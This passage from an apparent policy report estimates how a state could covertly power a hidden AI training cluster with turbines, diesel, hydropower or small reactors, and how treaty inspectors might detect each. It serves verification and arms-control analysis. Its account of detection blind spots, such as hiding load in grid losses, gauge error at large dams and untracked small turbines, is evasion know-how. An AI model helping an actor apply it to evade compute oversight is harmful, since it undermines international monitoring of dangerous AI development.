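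Russia was unusually well prepared to do this. Power Machines had built the same design under license, and Russian plants were already running dozens of similar machines, so trained crews and some spare parts were available. A state that diverted a model it had never operated would have a harder time. But Russia had to move four machines weighing hundreds of tons through a port to a closely watched place. A covert cluster's turbines could be a tenth of the size, and outsiders would not know where to look.

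### Could inspectors track turbine sales?

Proposals to control AI chips by tracking them rely on the small number of chipmakers. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips, so an inspector could start from its production records. Turbines come from 26 makers and engines from many more, and both have far more ordinary buyers than AI chips do.

Large turbines would still be easy to track. BloombergNEF's figures imply that factories can build about 46 GW of them a year, or about 150 machines at 300 MW each. The smaller turbines that suit a covert cluster would be harder to track, because their makers can build about 21 GW a year, or 700 to 1,400 machines at 15 to 30 MW each. The reference cluster needs five to 11 of them, less than 1% of a year's output, so a registry that omitted 1% of sales could omit all the plant's turbines.

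Manufacturers know a good deal about the turbines they have sold. Each turbine and many of its parts have serial numbers. The EPRI experts say that engineers have used the structure of these numbers to trace quality differences between suppliers. GE Vernova monitors thousands of generating units from a center in Atlanta, where staff check temperatures and vibration for signs of trouble. If an agreement gave inspectors access to such records, they could compare the machines sold with those at declared sites and ask the owners to account for any that were missing.

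Remote monitoring would not catch a cheater directly, because the owner can disconnect it and keep running the turbine. A turbine that stopped reporting could justify asking questions, but many legitimate owners never connect theirs because of security or cost.

Service contracts give a manufacturer more leverage. The hot section of an industrial turbine typically needs an overhaul after about 25,000 to 30,000 hours, or about three years of continuous running. Very few workshops can overhaul some models. In 2022 Siemens Energy had to send a turbine from the Nord Stream gas pipeline to Montreal for an overhaul, and Canadian sanctions held it there until the government granted a waiver. For an engine, Holbrook and colleagues cite Caterpillar's schedule, which calls for work on the upper part of the engine after 20,000 hours (a little over two years of continuous use) and a major overhaul after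 80,000 (about nine years). A training project that finished within two years might need only routine parts from the manufacturer, and a longer one could buy spare units in advance.

After the Crimea diversion, Siemens said it would deliver power equipment only to the site where the customer would install it, and let only certified staff do the installation. An agreement could require this of every maker, along with a check a year or two later that the machine was still there. This would have made the Crimea diversion much harder, since the turbines sat in Russia for a long time before they moved. It would do less to prevent resale. Holbrook and colleagues found speculators buying turbines with no site to put them on, so inspectors could treat an order without a destination as a sign of cheating only if the agreement banned such purchases.

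Tracking new sales would also miss turbines that already exist. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a registry that began with new sales would soon cover most of the computing power that mattered. A gas turbine can run for decades with replacement parts, so a state could use one it bought long before the agreement. To find older turbines, inspectors would need a full inventory of existing generators, including those in oil fields, factories, pipelines and navies, and many governments would refuse to let them inspect their navies.

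The biggest gap in tracking turbine sales is turbines that a cheating state makes itself. Sales records from GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi would help inspectors watch an importer that had few turbines to begin with, but they would not cover a CGT25 from a Chinese shipyard or a GTU-25P from Perm, Russia. Inspectors would need access to the factories to get those records, and the United States would have to open its own plants on the same terms. Tracking sales would therefore work worst in China and the United States, which have the most AI chips to hide and are the most likely places for a covert cluster.

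## Could diesel generators run a cluster for months?

A state that could not get turbines or gas engines might turn to diesel sets, the piston engines driving generators that most large data centers already keep for backup. Data centers keep them because customers deduct heavily from their payments when a service goes down. Legal 500's *Reliable Power* (2026), a legal guide to the Norwegian market, explains that batteries carry the load for the first few minutes of a power cut and diesels take over for the next hours. One set usually produces 2 to 4 MW and is about the size of a train carriage. Diesel suits backup power because it can be stored in an ordinary tank beside the engine, so a site can run even if nobody can deliver fuel.

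Amazon's planned campus in Hamlet, North Carolina, will have 21 buildings and 1,600 MW of diesel generators, 16 times the load of the 100 MW reference cluster, according to WHQR's *Public hearing planned for Amazon and Duke Energy data center project* (2026). Some AI sites have no diesel generators. Rojas (2026), in *An Atlanta computing hall built for an estimated 304,279 chips*, describes a hall at Microsoft's grid-powered Atlanta site with no generators or fuel tanks.

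### How long may a diesel set run?

A generator's rating is the power it may produce under stated conditions, including how many hours it runs each year. Manufacturers follow an international standard, ISO 8528-1, and add ratings of their own. Dozier's *Understanding Generator Set Ratings* explains Caterpillar's ratings with worked examples. The table applies those ratings to the reference cluster.

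| Rating | Maximum output | Highest average output | Hours per year | Sets running for 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency standby | 3 MW | 2.1 MW | 200 | 48 |
| Standby | 3 MW | 2.1 MW | 500 | 48 |
| Mission critical | 3 MW | 2.55 MW | 500 | 40 |
| Prime | 2.7 MW | 1.89 MW | Unlimited | 53 |
| Prime, for data centers | 2.7 MW | 2.7 MW | Unlimited | 38 |
| Continuous | 2.5 MW | 2.5 MW | Unlimited | 40 |

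A standby set may therefore run for 21 days a year, or eight days with the emergency rating. The engine can run longer, but Dozier warns that the wrong rating means more repairs, more downtime and an earlier overhaul.

The 3 MW, 2.7 MW and 2.5 MW examples look like the same engine sold under different ratings, since the prime set can also produce 3 MW in an emergency. If so, a state could take standby sets out of existing data centers and run them for months at about five-sixths of their maximum output. The data center rating allows higher output, but the standard lets the manufacturer take the reliability of the local grid into account, and a covert site would have no grid, so the continuous rating is the safer assumption. That rating applies only to a steady load, so the operator would still need batteries or software to smooth the swings in power demand during training.

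If each set works 95% of the time and fails independently, as in the gas estimates, the site would need to install 47 sets of 2.5 MW to keep 40 running. High-speed diesels typically need an oil change every 250 to 500 hours, so 40 running engines would need two to four oil changes a day in total.

### 170,000 gallons a day

A large diesel set burns about 0.07 gallons per kilowatt-hour, so the reference cluster uses:

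*100,000 kW × 24 hours × 0.07 gallons = 168,000 gallons a day*

That is 4,000 barrels, less than 0.1% of the diesel shipped between countries each day. The hard part is getting it to one site. A road tanker holds 8,000 to 10,000 gallons, so the cluster would need 17 to 21 deliveries a day, or one every 70 to 85 minutes. Liquefied natural gas would take 28 tankers a day, because it holds much less energy per gallon. Diesel trucks and tanks also need no refrigeration or insulation.

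| Site load | Diesel per day | Road tankers per day | Rail cars per day | Storage for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 16,800 gallons | 2 | Fewer than 1 | 12,000 barrels |
| 100 MW | 168,000 gallons | 17–21 | 6 | 120,000 barrels |
| 500 MW | 840,000 gallons | 84–105 | 28 | 600,000 barrels |

Rail, water and pipelines all work better than trucks at 100 MW. A train of 100 tank cars, each holding about 30,000 gallons, would supply the site for 18 days. A large river barge carries about 30,000 barrels, enough for a week, and a medium-sized oil tanker carries enough for 80 days. A 4-inch pipe could deliver 4,000 barrels a day with the fuel moving slower than walking pace. But a state willing to lay a pipe could often lay one for gas instead, and gas is much cheaper in the countries that produce it.

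Thirty days of diesel would fill one ordinary steel tank about 150 feet across and 40 feet high, and would cost about $20 million at $4 a gallon. Easy storage is diesel's main advantage over gas, since the same reserve of liquefied gas would need more than 8 million gallons of cold storage. With a full tank, a diesel site could keep running for a month if snow, strikes or broken bridges stopped deliveries.

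### What the power costs

Diesel prices rose sharply in 2026. The US retail average was $3.459 a gallon on January 12 (Kingston, *Benchmark diesel down 8th straight week*). After the US-Israeli war on Iran began on February 28, it reached a record $6.529 on September 21 (Land Line, *Diesel dip*, 2026). By December 1 it had fallen to $5.474 (FleetOwner, *Diesel prices extend November decline as Strait of Hormuz tensions resurface*).

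Besides the war, *US diesel below $6 a gallon at 2-month low on easing tensions* (2026) points to Ukraine's attacks on Russian refineries as a cause. The Middle East and Russia supplied almost 30% of the world's seaborne diesel exports in 2025. Terminal's *Європейська дизельна маржа знизилася до $60 за барель* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters column, reports that world seaborne exports fell from 7.4 million barrels a day to an average of 6.2 million in 2026. Crude oil supplies have recovered faster than the refineries, so diesel remains expensive. Land Line reports that the EIA expects a retail average of $5.03 a gallon in 2027.

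A covert site would buy diesel in bulk for less than the pump price. Taxes and distribution made up 35% of the US pump price in November 2025, or $1.34 a gallon, according to Rigzone's *EIA Sees USA Diesel Price Dropping in 2026* (2026). Subtracting $1.34 from the December 2026 pump price leaves about $4.14. European wholesale diesel cost about $160 a barrel in late November, or $3.81 a gallon. A bulk price of about $4 a gallon is a reasonable estimate.

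For the reference cluster, the calculation runs as follows:

- **Capital:** Legal 500's rough price is €1,000 per kilowatt, or roughly $1,200. The 47 sets have a standby capacity of 141 MW, so they cost about $169 million, or $20 per MWh at 8% over 20 years.
- **Staff and maintenance:** $15 per MWh, an assumption. It is about twice the allowance for gas engines because small diesels need more frequent service.
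- **Fuel:** 70 gallons per MWh × $4 is $280.

Diesel power costs about $315 per MWh in total, almost five times the $66 for gas engines on cheap American gas. Fuel makes up nearly 90% of the total, so writing the generators off over five years instead of 20 adds only about $28 per MWh.

| Diesel price per gallon | Where and when | Fuel per MWh | Total per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.06 | US futures, January 2026 | $144 | $179 |
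| $3.81 | European futures, late November 2026 | $267 | $302 |
| $4.14 | US retail without tax and distribution, December 2026 | $290 | $325 |
| $5.47 | US retail, December 2026 | $383 | $418 |
| $6.53 | US retail record, September 2026 | $457 | $492 |

Diesel looks much less expensive relative to gas outside the gas-producing countries. At $3.81 a gallon, it costs about $28 per million Btu, roughly the late-November spot price of gas in Europe and Japan. Gas engines there would therefore produce power for only about 11% less than diesel generators.

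In the United States, companies that buy engines for everyday power choose gas. Bryce reports in *Anthropic Goes Otto* that the AI developer Anthropic agreed in November to spend $3.4 billion on 1.7 GW of Caterpillar generators, all of which will burn gas.

### Plants that have run on diesel

Grand Cayman, in the Caribbean, is the best evidence that diesel generators can power a load like this one indefinitely. Its utility has about 160 MW of them, which supply nearly all of the island's electricity, roughly 80 MW on average. The fuel comes by sea. Most of the engines are larger and slower than those in data center generators, so they burn less fuel per kilowatt-hour.

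The Tarakhil plant outside Kabul is closer to what a government might build in a hurry. The US aid agency USAID paid about $335 million for the 105 MW plant, or roughly $3,200 per kilowatt. US auditors estimated that running it at full power would take $245 million of diesel a year. That is $266 per MWh, close to the fuel cost calculated above. Afghanistan could not afford it and imported cheaper electricity instead. Between February 2014 and April 2015 the plant produced less than 1% of the electricity it could have, and the auditors found that frequent starting and stopping was wearing it out.

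Rented diesel generators have also run for years. When drought cut Uganda's hydropower in the mid-2000s, the government hired about 100 MW of them from the rental company Aggreko. World Bank researchers estimated that emergency power in Africa cost $200 to $300 per MWh, and that it cost Uganda about 3% of national income a year. South Africa's state utility, Eskom, burns diesel in large turbines when its coal plants fail, and in November 2022 it announced that it had run out of money to buy diesel.

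The Diavik diamond mine in northern Canada ran on tens of megawatts of diesel power. Trucks could reach it only over an ice road that opened for about two months a year, so the company stored most of a year's fuel on site. In 2006 a warm winter closed the road early, and the company had to fly diesel in.

The closest case among data centers is a plan for Amazon's Hamlet campus, where the utility Duke Energy will run 57 diesel engines as "bridge power" until the grid connection is ready. These engines are in addition to the campus's backup sets. NCDEQ (2026), North Carolina's environmental regulator, issued the permits on August 28 and requires Duke to retire the engines within a year of starting them. Rives and Bennett (2026) report that the campus is waiting for a new substation and transmission line.

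The draft permit would have limited those engines to 6.06 million gallons a year, according to NCLCV's *Technical Comments Opposing Amazon's and Duke Energy's Draft Permits* (2026), a campaign group's submission. That is enough fuel to generate about 10 MW on average over the year, or 100 MW for 36 days. The companies accepted emissions limits to avoid a stricter federal review, so the cap results from pollution law and is a poor guide to what the engines could do. A state that ignored the law could run them for as long as it could get fuel.

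### How long is the wait for new sets?

Large diesel sets are as hard to buy as gas engines, partly because some of the same companies make both. Caterpillar, Cummins and Rolls-Royce quote waits of up to 107 weeks, according to Koppelman, Daldrup and colleagues. A fund affiliated with their publisher, Hunterbrook, had bet on a rival, Generac, but other evidence also points to long waits. Owens (2026) reports in *Caterpillar expands production of engines and turbines to meet data center demand* that Caterpillar's order backlog reached $78 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost double the figure a year earlier. The company is taking orders for large engines into 2029, according to Zacks' *Can Generac's Data Center Push Unlock a Multi-Year Growth Cycle* (2026).

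Generac has advertised much shorter waits. In Data Center Frontier's *Generators, Gas, and Grid Strategy*, an executive promises sets without enclosures in under 30 to 35 weeks and packaged units in under 50. Those times may not hold, because Generac's data center backlog nearly tripled between July and the end of September 2026, to about $4.5 billion. Amazon alone expects $2.4 billion of deliveries in 2027 and 2028. Generac also buys its engines from a few suppliers, and large engines are scarce.

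Smaller generators arrive sooner. *Generator Lead Times in 2026* (2026), a vendor's guide, gives lead times of 12 to 30 weeks for units of 500 to 600 kW. But the reference cluster would need about 200 of them running at once, each needing its own wiring and oil changes.

A state with many data centers could avoid the wait for new generators by using their backup sets. The reference cluster's 47 sets are 8% of the number Amazon will keep in reserve at Hamlet, and a treaty that closed large data centers would leave their backup sets idle.

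### Where diesel stops being practical

Cost alone would not rule out diesel for a short run. A 100-day run at 100 MW would burn 16.8 million gallons, which cost about $67 million. But a gas pipeline soon becomes cheaper. At American prices, diesel costs the site about $600,000 a day more than gas. A Texas developer budgeted $3.9 million a mile for a large gas line, and at that price the fuel savings would pay for a 20-mile connection in a little over four months. With imported gas at $27, this would take almost two years, so an importing state has less reason to switch.

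Diesel generators could run a 10 MW cluster for years. Two tankers a day are easy to arrange, and the electricity would cost about $28 million a year. At 100 MW, trucks could supply enough fuel for a few months, but a longer run would need a railway siding, a dock or a pipeline. A 500 MW site would need a tanker every 14 to 17 minutes and $1.2 billion of fuel a year, so diesel would make sense only beside a port or refinery, if at all. Inspectors could also look for heavy fuel traffic.

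These limits would hinder a cheating state more in a long project than in a short training run. The reference cluster could exceed the strictest draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about ten hours, using 70,000 gallons of diesel, or seven to nine tankers. It could repeat that run about 50 times before its generators reached the 500-hour standby limit. Diesel would be a poor main supply for the decade-long covert project that the AI Futures Project describes, but it could power the first few months while crews finished a gas line, and then serve as backup.

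## Could a dedicated hydropower station supply the cluster?

A hydropower station runs on falling river water, so unlike a gas or diesel plant, it could power a cluster for decades without a fuel pipeline or tankers. But a new dam takes years to build, and most rivers run low for part of the year.

### How much water 100 MW takes

A dam or tunnel sends water down a steep pipe, and the falling water spins a turbine that drives a generator. The output is:

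*Power = water density × gravity × flow × height × efficiency*

Water has a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic meter, and gravity is 9.81 meters per second squared. The height is the vertical drop from the reservoir's surface to the water below the turbine. A modern station turns about 90% of the water's energy into electricity. For the 100 MW reference cluster and a 100-meter drop:

*Flow = 100,000,000 watts ÷ (1,000 × 9.81 × 100 × 0.9) = 113 cubic meters a second*

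That is nearly twice the average flow of the Thames in London. The table gives the flow for other sites, in cubic meters a second.

| Site load | 30-meter drop | 100-meter drop | 500-meter drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 38 | 11 | 2.3 |
| 100 MW | 378 | 113 | 23 |
| 500 MW | 1,890 | 566 | 113 |

Mountain countries can therefore get 100 MW from quite a small river.

Like gas turbines, hydropower generators supply inertia and fault current but can't follow the swings of a training load. Water in a long pipe has momentum, so closing a gate too quickly can burst the pipe. The site would therefore need the same batteries or software as a gas plant.

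### A new dam would arrive too late

Hydropower stations that opened in 2025 will produce power for an average of $62 per MWh, according to Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) in *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, the International Renewable Energy Agency's yearly cost survey. Costs range from $35 to $227 per MWh, and the average outside China is $70. The stations cost an average of $2,079 per kilowatt to build and have an average capacity factor of 43%.

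At that capacity factor, a station needs 233 MW of turbines to average 100 MW. With the financing used for the gas estimates, 8% over 20 years, the capital cost is $56 per MWh. Maintenance adds $11, assuming it costs 2% of the construction cost per year, the rate Dardour and colleagues use for large stations. The total of $67 is almost the same as for gas engines on cheap American gas. If the state wrote the dam off over five years, the total would be about $149.

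The bigger problem is how long a hydropower station takes to build. Dams, tunnels and other civil works usually make up 50% to 70% of the cost, and a state has to build them on site. In the United States, a new project takes an average of seven years to license and another five to ten to build, according to rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*. A cheating government could skip the license, but it would still have to do the construction. Iceland built the 690 MW Kárahnjúkar project quickly, and that still took more than four years. Ethiopia started its 5,150 MW dam on the Blue Nile in 2011 and inaugurated it in 2025.

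If a state began building a dam when it diverted its chips, the chips might be wearing out by the time the dam opened. The construction site would also be large and obvious throughout. A new dam could help only if the project lasted a decade or more, or if the state had started building it for ordinary reasons before the agreement.

### Taking over a station that already exists

A government can instead reassign the output of an existing station, which takes months. Bitcoin miners have used existing stations this way at about the scale the cluster would need. They run warehouses of specialized computers that earn new coins by solving mathematical puzzles, and electricity is their main running cost.

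In November 2019, a businessman in Sichuan, in southwest China, had just made a deal with a state-owned hydropower plant to build a Bitcoin mining farm. Caixin's *The Fall of China's Last Bitcoin Mining Haven* (2021) reports that the farm had been running for about a year and a half by June 2021, so construction took only a few months. At its peak, the farm had 80,000 machines and 80 employees. Mining machines at the time drew roughly 1.3 to 3 kW each, so its load would have been between 100 and 240 MW.

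Bhutan, a Himalayan kingdom of about 800,000 people, is a second example. The Bitcoin mining company Bitdeer signed a development agreement with Bhutan's state holding company in May 2023 and finished a mine at Gedu that July. ForkLog reported that satellite images suggest the mine has a capacity of about 100 MW.

An AI cluster would take longer, because it needs faster networking and usually liquid cooling, but some miners are already converting their sites. Bhutan News Network's *GMC collaborates with Canadian tech corp* (2026) reports that SATO, a small Canadian company, is converting a 20 MW hydropower-fed mine in Québec to AI. In June 2026, SATO also signed a letter of intent that reserves 100 MW for an AI campus in Bhutan, starting with 5 MW. The company is losing money and the letter is not binding, so the campus may never be built.

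The main cost of reassignment is the revenue the electricity would otherwise have earned. That can be very little in Sichuan's rainy season, for which TechNode's *Markets not floods will drown bitcoin miners* (2020) gives local prices as low as $10 per MWh. If the state has to replace the power for its other customers, it pays $60 per MWh or more for new generation elsewhere.

### Wet seasons and dry seasons

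A station's firm power is the output it can guarantee when the river is low. Run-of-river stations store little or no water, so their output rises and falls with the flow. A run-of-river station that ran at full power for six wet months and at a quarter of full power for six dry ones would need 400 MW of turbines to guarantee 100 MW. If the state built it new and wasted the surplus, the power would cost about $116 per MWh instead of $67.

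A reservoir can carry water from one season to the next, but it has to be large. Suppose the river brings 40 cubic meters a second during a 150-day dry season and the cluster needs 113. The reservoir must supply the other 73, or about 950 million cubic meters over the season. A lake of 50 square kilometers would fall by 19 meters, and as its level fell, the water would have a shorter drop to the turbines, so each megawatt would take more water.

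Miners in China adapted to the wet and dry seasons by sending their machines across the country. Rauchs (2021), of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, tracked the shift using data from four mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their earnings. Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% at the start of the 2020 wet season to 61.1% at its peak. Over the same months, the share of Xinjiang, a northwestern region where miners mostly used coal power, fell from 55.1% to 9.6%.

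A training cluster is poorly suited to moving twice a year. A cryptocurrency mining machine runs independently and needs little more than power and an internet connection, whereas a training cluster's chips depend on dense cabling that takes weeks to install and test. Moving the chips would also give more people a chance to notice them.

Running a covert cluster on diesel through the dry season would cost less than leaving it idle. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the capital cost of an H100 data center at about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over four years. At that price, leaving 67,000 H100s idle for six months would waste about $380 million, while running them on diesel would cost about $138 million. However, diesel would bring back tanker deliveries for half the year.

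A short project could avoid the dry season, since Sichuan's wet season lasts about six months, long enough for a 100-day training run. But drought can still cut output in the wet season. In August 2022, normally the wettest time of year, a drought halved the province's hydropower output, and the government shut factories to save electricity.

### What China's ban did to the miners

To attract bitcoin miners, Sichuan set up zones in 2019 where energy-intensive businesses could use summer hydropower that would otherwise go to waste. In June 2021, after the central government turned against mining, the province ordered the Heishui farm and 25 other projects to close. Barrett (2021) reports in *China is rationing hydropower—and Bitcoin mines are getting cut off* that officials made local power companies responsible for finding the miners. Between mid-May and June 21, the computing power of the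 bitcoin network fell by 48%.

Some owners of small hydropower stations then advertised them on Xianyu, Alibaba's secondhand marketplace. Borak's *Hydropower plants go on sale in China amid mining crackdown* attributes the sales to the loss of the miners' business. Yicai Global's *China small hydropower plant owners want out due to operational issues* attributes them to long-running losses and pressure from environmental regulators. Forkast reports that Sichuan had put 5,131 small stations through an environmental review and suspended 1,360 of them by June 30. The mining ban was less than two weeks old by then and can hardly explain that many suspensions, so Yicai Global's account seems more likely for most owners, though both pressures may have applied to some.

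The ban did not end mining in China. *Despite ban, Bitcoin mining continues in China* (Morris, 2022) reports that the country again had 21% of the world total by December 2021. Bitcoin mining used at least 10 GW worldwide at the time, so China's share would be about 2 GW, or 20 reference clusters. *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (South China Morning Post, 2025) puts the share at 14% in October 2025, with the ban still in force. These shares are rough because the data come from mining pools and miners can disguise where they connect from.

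Even so, a lot of forbidden computing survived in China, where the government owned most of the grid and wanted to eliminate it. Miners could split up into thousands of small sites, an advantage that a training cluster lacks. The revival of mining is also weak evidence about hydropower, because Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025) places much of it in Xinjiang, where the cheap electricity comes mostly from coal.

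### Factories with their own dams

Aluminum companies have run smelters on dedicated hydropower for more than a century. A smelter needs firm power even more than a training cluster does, because it runs current through molten material around the clock, and the metal can freeze in the pots if the power fails for more than a few hours. In British Columbia, Rio Tinto's Kemano station, which has a capacity of about 900 MW and a drop of nearly 800 meters, has supplied the Kitimat smelter since 1954. Iceland built the Kárahnjúkar hydropower station mainly to supply one Alcoa smelter.

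The Manhattan Project also looked for hydropower when it needed a site with about 100 MW for making plutonium. Its engineers chose Hanford, in Washington State, partly because large federal dams on the Columbia River could supply it. The dams were public knowledge, and the government kept only the customer secret.

Norway gets about 90% of its electricity from hydropower, and its cold water and low prices attract data centers. In July 2025, Aker and Nscale announced a 230 MW AI site near Narvik, with plans for 100,000 Nvidia chips. Sites like this draw power from the national grid, which pools the output of many dams, so they show that hydropower suits AI but not that one station can power a cluster alone. Norway's closest match to a dedicated station is the 108 MW Vemork plant, which Norsk Hydro opened in 1911 to run a fertilizer factory.

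Bhutan's cryptocurrency mines are the nearest precedent for a government quietly using hydropower for computing. *Gambling to develop* (Yusuf, 2026) reports that the state holding company began buying mining hardware in 2019 and set up four mines. Spending had reached an estimated $539 million by mid-2023. The country had 2,500 MW of generating capacity in 2024. It planned 600 MW of mining with Bitdeer, which ForkLog says is more than the rest of Bhutan uses.

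Bhutan's government never announced the four cryptocurrency mines. IR Insider's *Secret Bhutanese Crypto Mining Facilities Location Unveiled* reports that the first sign of its involvement came from court papers in the bankruptcies of two cryptocurrency lenders, BlockFi and Celsius. Forbes located the mines in satellite images in November 2023, about three years after construction began. According to Business Insider, the images showed long rectangular buildings in forested mountains, with high-capacity power lines and transformers connecting them to hydroelectric plants.

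The mines had also appeared in Bhutan's national accounts. IT imports rose from 4.3 billion ngultrum in 2021 to 11.9 billion (about $150 million) in 2022, then fell back to 4 billion. Asia News Network's *Bhutan invests USD 539 million on cryptocurrency* links a fall in electricity exports to the mines' power use. According to the IMF's *Bhutan 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), the central bank lent foreign reserves to state companies to start the mining, and hydropower export earnings fell 25.5% in the year to June 2024.

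Outsiders still can't tell whether the mines are running. Yusuf writes that Bhutan was depositing about $90 million of bitcoin a month at the end of 2025. Bitcoinist's *Bhutan Transfers $8 Million In Bitcoin Amid Ongoing Bitcoin Liquidation* (2026) reports that no sizable deposit had reached the country's known wallets for over a year. Export earnings recovered by 31% in the year to June 2025, which would fit a halt in mining, but a large new hydropower station also began operating around then.

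### Where did the electricity go?

Foreign governments already know where every large dam is and can estimate how much electricity it generates, whereas a gas turbine on a trailer can appear without warning. If a state reassigned a hydropower station to a hidden cluster, inspectors would therefore have to work out who was using the power.

Inspectors could estimate the station's output by putting the flow through its turbines and the height of the drop into the power formula. A gauge downstream measures the river's flow, and satellites measure the reservoir's area and height, which show how much water the operator is storing or releasing. Inspectors would subtract any water that goes over the spillway, which makes no electricity and shows up as white water in images.

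Researchers already do the first part of this for Chinese dams on the upper Mekong. The Mekong Dam Monitor, which the Stimson Center helped start in 2020, estimates reservoir levels from satellite images and compares them with river gauges downstream. It doesn't need China's cooperation because the river flows on into other countries. A dam on a river that stays inside one country would be harder to check because that country would own the gauges.

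The estimate is less useful at larger stations. The US Geological Survey rates a gauge's record as good if 95% of its daily figures are within 10% of the true flow. An error of 10% is 20 MW at a station that averages 200 MW, so inspectors would notice if the state left a 100 MW cluster out of the reported output. At a station that averages 1,000 MW, the error is as large as the cluster. At Three Gorges, which averages more than 11,000 MW, the method could not detect the cluster.

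A careful cheater could report the output truthfully and lie about the customers. Inspectors would then have to check the use of the power, and what they could find depends on who had it before:

- **A factory.** A smelter needs about 14 MWh per tonne of aluminum, so 100 MW makes about 63,000 tonnes a year. If a state attributes a cluster's power to a smelter, inspectors can look for that metal in trade records, and for the 125,000 tonnes or so of alumina needed to make it.
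- **A foreign buyer.** The neighbor has its own meters, so it would see its imports fall, as India could with Bhutan.
- **Nobody.** In a wet season, a station may spill water because no one wants the power. A cluster that used this water would take electricity from no one, and the only change at the dam would be a quieter spillway.

Factories that run on hydropower can go idle for reasons unrelated to a hidden cluster. After Alcoa stopped making aluminum at Badin, North Carolina, in the 2000s, it kept its four dams on the Yadkin River and sold the power on the open market. In China, Yunnan province ordered smelters to cut output in 2022 and 2023 because its reservoirs were low. Inspectors would see many closures like these, and each time they could check whether the dam's output had also fallen or was being sold to another buyer. At Badin, sales records could have shown where the power went.

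Grid losses can also make a cluster harder to detect. Many national grids lose 5% to 15% of their electricity in wires and through theft. A 100 MW cluster would use about 3% of the power on a 3,000 MW grid, which a state could report as slightly higher losses. A fully off-grid station can't hide a cluster this way, because all its power leaves on a few lines.

*What Drives Crypto Mining?* (Komaromi, Grinberg et al., 2026) uses customs data from the main exporting countries to estimate where mining machines went. The same method would miss smuggled AI chips, but it could point to a hydropower country that had bought far more servers than its known data centers could hold.

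### Which states have suitable stations?

Six countries hold about 60% of the world's hydropower capacity, according to REN21's *Renewables 2025 Global Status Report* (2025): China with 30%, then Brazil, Canada, the United States, Russia and India. Many smaller countries also have more than enough hydropower for a 100 MW cluster.

| Kind of state | Examples | Why it could spare 100 MW | What would show the loss |
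|---|---|---|---|
| Very large fleets | China, Brazil, Canada, United States, Russia, India | It is a tiny share of total output | Little in national figures; inspectors would have to check single stations |
| Small exporters with a surplus | Bhutan, Paraguay, Laos | Home demand is low in the wet season | Lower exports, which the buyer also meters |
| Dams built for smelters | Iceland, Norway, Tajikistan | One customer takes a large share | Less metal |
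| Hydropower states short of electricity | Zambia, North Korea | Only by cutting off other users | Longer blackouts |

Surpluses in the second group may be shrinking. NewsBTC's *Paraguay's Cheap Hydropower Is Drawing a New Rival for Bitcoin Miners* (2026) describes AI data centers competing with miners for cheap power near the Itaipu dam. In Laos, crypto mines used more than a third of the country's electricity output in one recent year, according to 1619 Education, and officials there link worsening blackouts to the mines.

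Dry states such as Saudi Arabia and Kuwait can't use hydropower, but they have plenty of gas. China has the most hydropower and a large stock of AI chips, and in 2021 Sichuan alone had more than a thousand small stations under suspension. Those stations should not have been generating power, so inspectors could easily spot a suspicious one by checking whether water was running through its turbines.

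## Could a small nuclear reactor do it?

A nuclear reactor would nearly remove the problem of fuel deliveries, because a reactor for the 100 MW reference cluster would need only a few tonnes of uranium a year. Splitting uranium atoms gives off heat, which makes steam to drive a turbine and generator.

Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility of powering a hidden cluster with small reactors when they argue that inspectors should track chips and not rely on finding data centers. They note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, with outputs of tens to low hundreds of megawatts. They write that setting up hundreds of megawatts in secret would be "non-trivial" but "seems feasible".

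### Types of small reactor

A typical large reactor produces about 1,000 MW of electricity. A small modular reactor produces up to about 300 MW and is largely built in sections in factories. A microreactor produces up to about 20 MW. Floating plants carry small reactors on a barge, and naval reactors power warships and Russia's icebreakers.

Reactor types also differ in fuel. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits easily, and enrichment raises that share. Ordinary power stations use fuel enriched to 3–5%. Many microreactors need 5–20%, a grade called HALEU (high-assay low-enriched uranium), because a small core with richer fuel can run for years between refuelings. American submarines use uranium enriched to about 93%, which is weapons grade.

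| Reactor | Type | Output | Enrichment | Refueling interval | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linglong One, China | Small modular | 125 MW | Under 5% | 2 years | Final tests before fuel loading |
| BWRX-300, Canada | Small modular | 300 MW | Under 5% | 1–2 years | Under construction |
| Last Energy PWR-20, US | Microreactor | 20 MW | Under 5% | 6 years | Pilot awaiting permission to start |
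| Radiant Kaleidos, US | Microreactor | 1 MW | Just under 20% | 5 years | Final review before fuel loading |
| *Akademik Lomonosov*, Russia | Floating | 70 MW | Under 20% | About 3 years | Running |
| Its successors | Floating | About 105 MW | Under 20% | 5 years or more | Under construction |
| Virginia-class submarine, US | Naval | About 30 MW to the propeller | About 93% | None in 33 years | In service |

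The refueling intervals for reactors that have not yet run are their designers' figures.

### China's Linglong One

Linglong One, on Hainan island, is the closest match to the reference cluster. Construction was supposed to begin in 2017, but regulatory problems delayed it until 2021, according to the American Nuclear Society's *China's new Linglong One reactor just one piece of nuclear expansion*. World Nuclear News' *Hot testing of Chinese SMR under way* (2026) gives a start date of July 13, 2021, and a planned construction period of 58 months, which ended in May 2026.

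The owner has missed a later target too. OKDIARIO's *China switched on a mini nuclear reactor only 14 meters tall* cites a Reuters report from December 2025, in which an official expected commercial operation in the first half of 2026. In mid-October, engineers were still heating the cooling system to its working temperature without nuclear fuel, and they hoped to load fuel before the end of the year.

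If the reactor starts on the last day of 2026, it will have taken about five and a half years to build. The EIA reports that Chinese firms usually take five to seven years to build a reactor, so the smaller size has saved little time so far. China's other small power reactor, a gas-cooled design at Shidao Bay, took nine years to reach the grid and two more to enter commercial operation in 2023.

### Russia's floating plants

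Russia's *Akademik Lomonosov*, the only floating nuclear power station in operation, supplies heat and electricity to Pevek, an Arctic port of about 5,000 people. Digges (2026), in *Floating nuclear power was a Russian curiosity*, reports that the station took 13 years to build instead of the planned four. Digges writes for Bellona, an environmental group that has criticized the project from the start.

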